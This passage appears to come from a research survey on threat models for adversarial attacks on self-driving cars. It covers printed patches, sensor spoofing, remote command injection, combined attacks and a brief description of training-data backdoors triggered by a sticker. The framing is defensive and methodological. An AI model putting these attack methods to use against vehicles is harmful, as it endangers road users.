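Outside driving, there is some evidence about how attackers behave. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that real attackers use simple tactics. The title refers to the usual research method, which uses a network's gradients to find the most damaging change to its input. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from this kind of attack.

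They then obtained data from a security company whose software detects phishing websites. In July 2022 the detector was unsure about 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and a small sample of the rest used tricks known for decades. This is good evidence that simple tricks still work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients, because a page that fooled the detector completely would not have been among the uncertain ones. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet prove the claim in their title.

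Their criticism of how researchers measure the money and work an attack takes is harder to dispute. They found 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only 3 gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's own work. Researchers usually count queries instead, which are inputs the attacker tests on the target. In a 2021 phishing contest, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. But the third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winning team submitted last, so the attack with fewer queries may have taken much more human work.

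For cars, this suggests reporting how many hours of skilled work and failed attempts an attack took, as well as the price of the equipment. It also means a defence can be useful without stopping every attacker. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) recommends making an attack cost more than it is worth, since perfect security is usually impossible.

Later work has partly defended research on gradient attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker without gradients could follow much the same strategy by trying random changes and keeping the best one. If so, a gradient attack can reveal a weakness that less sophisticated attackers might also find, but more slowly. However, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still describes gradient attacks as impractical against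 software that detects network intrusions.

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI what outsiders can access. Only 4.1% said that outsiders could reach both the model and its inputs, as a white-box attack requires, while 34.6% said that outsiders could reach the inputs, whether or not they could reach the model. Outsiders typically could make no queries to the model, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number, while many published attacks need between 100 and 1,000.

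Only about 9% of the participants worked in or for the car industry, and attackers have unusual access to cars. Anyone can put something in front of a car's camera, and someone who buys a car can make unlimited queries by showing it as many signs as they like and watching how it responds. Outsiders can't buy a robotaxi and take it apart, however, so an attack on one may have to work without any practice on the target. Grosse and colleagues call for more research on attacks that must work without such practice.

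### Five attackers and the research each one justifies

| Attacker | What they can change | What they may know | A suitable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passer-by with printed material | One or a few objects in public view, fixed in advance; large local changes to the image | Published networks, but not the car's own | A complete car drives past at normal speed, in varied light, with fusion, tracking and maps switched on |
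| Roadside attacker with equipment | Light, laser or radio signals, timed to the car but limited by range and aim | The sensor's design, learned from an identical unit | A moving car, with aiming errors and the other sensors working |
| Thief with brief access | A covering on a sensor, or messages from a device attached to the wiring | How to use a bought tool, or one model's message formats | Time needed beside a parked car, then what the car does with the tape or device in place |
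| Remote intruder | Sensor data and commands that pass through the computers they control | Possibly everything about the software, recovered from a car they own | Start from one compromised computer, with the gateway and ECU limits working; count the cars within reach |
| Insider or state | Any combination, including signed updates and training data | Everything | Whether independent brakes and limits still work, and how fast the company can stop and restore a fleet |

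A model in which the attacker slightly changes every pixel fits only the last two attackers. Large changes to one part of the image fit the first two. Action perturbation fits a remote intruder, an insider or a thief who has tapped the right wire, and researchers should limit it to commands the steering or brake ECU will accept.

The knowledge column has exceptions. Openpilot is open source, so even a passer-by can learn everything about its network. Wong and colleagues similarly justify their attacker by saying that it might recognise that the target uses a public network and download a copy. The attacker still has to wait for the car to reach a place they control.

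Researchers can also give a weak attacker full knowledge of the network. If a poster fails even when its designer has that knowledge, a real passer-by using the same method will probably fail too. But if the poster works, the passer-by, who knows less, may still fail.

A threat model should also specify whether the attacker knows about the defences. Sahu and colleagues built a detector for corrupted camera images and tested it against attackers who were unaware of it. They argue that evading it would take very precise sound or radio signals, which background noise would disturb. This argument is reasonable for a roadside attacker, but a remote intruder who edits the images digitally doesn't need such signals, so the detector needs a separate test against that attacker.

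An insider could attack before the car is built by tampering with its training data. Demontis and colleagues describe how this can create a backdoor, so that the car drives normally until it encounters a trigger, such as a yellow sticker on a stop sign. Whoever puts up the sticker needs no technical skill. Backdoors could also come from suppliers, since 48.1% of participants in the survey by Grosse and colleagues adapt models that other organisations trained.

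### When false commands are worth studying anyway

Even if nobody takes over a car's steering, the car's movements can differ from its commands for ordinary reasons, such as delay. If a command takes effect *τ* seconds late, the car carries out *u(t − τ)* instead of *u(t)*, so the error is *d = u(t − τ) − u(t)*. If the software changes the steering by up to 10° per second, a delay of 0.1 seconds causes an error of up to 1°. The error changes direction as the steering does, which can make the car weave.

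Wear is another reason. Suppose a car is travelling at 72 km/h and its software requests braking of 8 m/s², but worn brakes deliver only 80% of that. The stopping distance rises from 25 metres to about 31. A policy trained with such errors might leave a larger gap or start braking earlier. A stuck actuator is more serious, because it holds a fixed value *c* whatever the software requests, so *d = c − u*. This has the same effect as an attacker who replaces the command.

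The usual limit on action perturbations doesn't describe worn brakes well. At full braking, the worn brakes in this example lose 1.6 m/s². If researchers allow an error of up to 1.6 m/s² at all times, a command to brake at 1 m/s² could turn into acceleration of 0.6 m/s², which worn brakes would never cause. A policy trained against this attacker may become too cautious in normal traffic. For research on wear, an error proportional to the command, such as *d = −0.2u*, is more realistic.

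The third use is to find a worst case. Suppose a policy has no memory and is not too sensitive to its input. If researchers show that the car tolerates every steering error up to some size, they have also shown that it tolerates any sensor attack that causes no larger error, including attacks not yet invented.

Sending false commands is also the most direct way to test a backup system. Independent brakes should stop the car whether the bad command came from an intruder, an attack on a camera or a programming mistake, so researchers can test them without knowing which cause is most likely.

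### Attackers who combine routes

An attacker who wants the easiest way to reach a goal has no reason to use methods from only one research category. Zhang, Luo and colleagues' survey of sensor attacks describes an experiment in which Zhu and colleagues combined a printed patch with sound that disturbed the camera's stabiliser. The patch alone caused no detection error, but adding the sound did. An attacker could leave such a patch in public and use the sound to choose which car to affect.

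Zhang, Luo and colleagues also list combinations that researchers have hardly studied, such as attacking camera and lidar together, or satellite positioning and inertial sensors together. They tested another idea on recorded driving data by shifting the car's estimate of its own position by less than a metre. Every other vehicle then appeared to be in the wrong place, and in one case the prediction software predicted that a vehicle would accelerate towards the car. An attacker might cause this shift by spoofing the satellite signal, without placing anything on the road. The experiment did not include a moving car, so it is unclear whether the car would have braked.

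Combining attacks usually makes each attempt harder. If two attacks are independent and each works half the time, both work only a quarter of the time. Combining them is still worthwhile if the car compares its sensors and each attack alone would cause a dangerous reaction only 5% of the time. Break-ins can make roadside attacks easier. For example, an owner's hacked account may reveal where the car is, so a roadside attacker no longer has to guess when it will arrive.

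Other combinations add little. For example, an intruder who can already command the steering has little need for a poster that fools the cameras. Researchers should therefore compare a combined attack with the best single attack the same attacker could carry out, and report how much the second route adds.

### Rewriting "the attacker perturbs the camera input"

This sentence could describe a teenager with a poster or an intelligence agency that controls the car's computers. The table gives a more useful version for the passer-by, with illustrative numbers.

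| Part of the threat model | Statement |
|---|---|
| Goal | Make a driverless taxi brake hard on an open road with no obstacle ahead |
| Access | The attacker can put up one poster beside a public road, but can't touch the taxi, enter its computers or affect its other sensors |
| Budget | $500 and two weeks of work by one person who can use published software |
| Knowledge | Public object detectors, but not the taxi's own network or its responses |
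| Timing | The attacker fixes the pattern in advance and doesn't know when the taxi will pass or exactly where in its lane it will be |
| Physical limits | The poster covers at most 2 m², uses colours that an ordinary printer can produce, and has to work from 40 to 10 metres away, by day and by night, in dry weather and rain |
| Target | The complete driving system, including lidar, fusion, tracking and maps, at 50 km/h |
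| Measured outcome | The share of runs in which the taxi brakes harder than 4 m/s² without a real hazard, compared with runs past an ordinary poster |

Each line changes the experiment. At 50 km/h, the taxi covers the 30 metres in about 2.2 seconds, so a pattern that fools the detector in only a few scattered frames will probably fail. The knowledge line means researchers can't tune the pattern on the taxi's own network. The ordinary poster shows how often the taxi brakes for no reason when the pattern is absent.

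The attacker's goal matters too. If the attacker only wanted to stop a taxi, a traffic cone would be cheaper and more reliable, and the poster would not be worth studying. A poster that makes the car brake hard at speed is more worth studying, because the braking could cause a rear-end collision, and placing a cone in moving traffic is dangerous and easy to notice.

Researchers also need enough runs to estimate how often the attack works. If the taxi never brakes hard in 100 independent runs, they can be 95% confident that the attack works less than about 3% of the time. They would probably do most of the runs in a simulator and the rest on a test track, to check that the printed poster looks the same through a real camera.

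Researchers studying a remote intruder should make almost the opposite assumptions from those they make about a physical attacker. The intruder controls a computer between the camera and the driving software, may know the network completely and can change any pixel at any moment. The attack is limited by the time needed to calculate each change, rather than by size, colour or weather. Researchers should also compare its results with those of false steering or brake commands sent from the same computer, because an intruder who can send such commands may not need to alter the camera images.
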